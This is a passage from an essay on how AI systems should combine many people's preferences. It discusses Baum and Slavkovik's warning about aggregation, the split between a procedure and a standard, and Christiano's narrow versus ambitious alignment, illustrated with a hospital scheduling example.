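Kevin Baum (not the Baum cited on standing) and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, accept that such systems need aggregation but warn against expecting too much from it. They argue that combining people's judgements does not spare designers from moral philosophy, because it "merely relocates" the moral decisions to the choices about standing, measurement and aggregation described in the first section. They recommend making the assumptions explicit and leaving them open to challenge and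 revision. They would also keep some matters out of the collective rule. For example, someone who objects to nudity should be able to have their own phone block it, whatever most users think.

The system's rule doesn't always have to combine preferences. A hospital could give out beds in order of arrival, for example, and might have good reasons to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a procedure for making decisions from a standard of what is right, and they allow aggregation as a procedure. On that view, a vote can settle which visiting timetable the hospital adopts without proving that it is the best one. This seems the most sensible position, and it narrows the dispute, because both sides can accept an explicit vote within limits that protect individuals, and can overrule it when the reasons behind the votes turn out to be bad.

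### Can the question wait?

Some AI researchers think developers can put off most of the problem of combining preferences. Paul Christiano distinguishes an ambitious approach, which tries to work out what people ultimately want, from a narrow one, which builds machines that help people do what they are already trying to do. A narrow system that reliably helps one person avoids many of the questions about combining preferences. If AI improves gradually, and no single system gains decisive power, people will also have many chances to correct mistakes. On this view, only a system that ruled the world would need a complete theory of how to combine everyone's preferences.

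That is a fair reason not to wait for a complete theory. But the hospital system is narrow by these standards and still serves hundreds of people who want different things. Even an assistant that works for one surgeon will request operating slots that other surgeons want. Methods that work for one person may also fail when developers apply them to a group, and it is better to discover this with a rota than with a decision nobody can reverse. The hospital needs some way to decide who works next weekend, even if it leaves open how to compare populations of different sizes.
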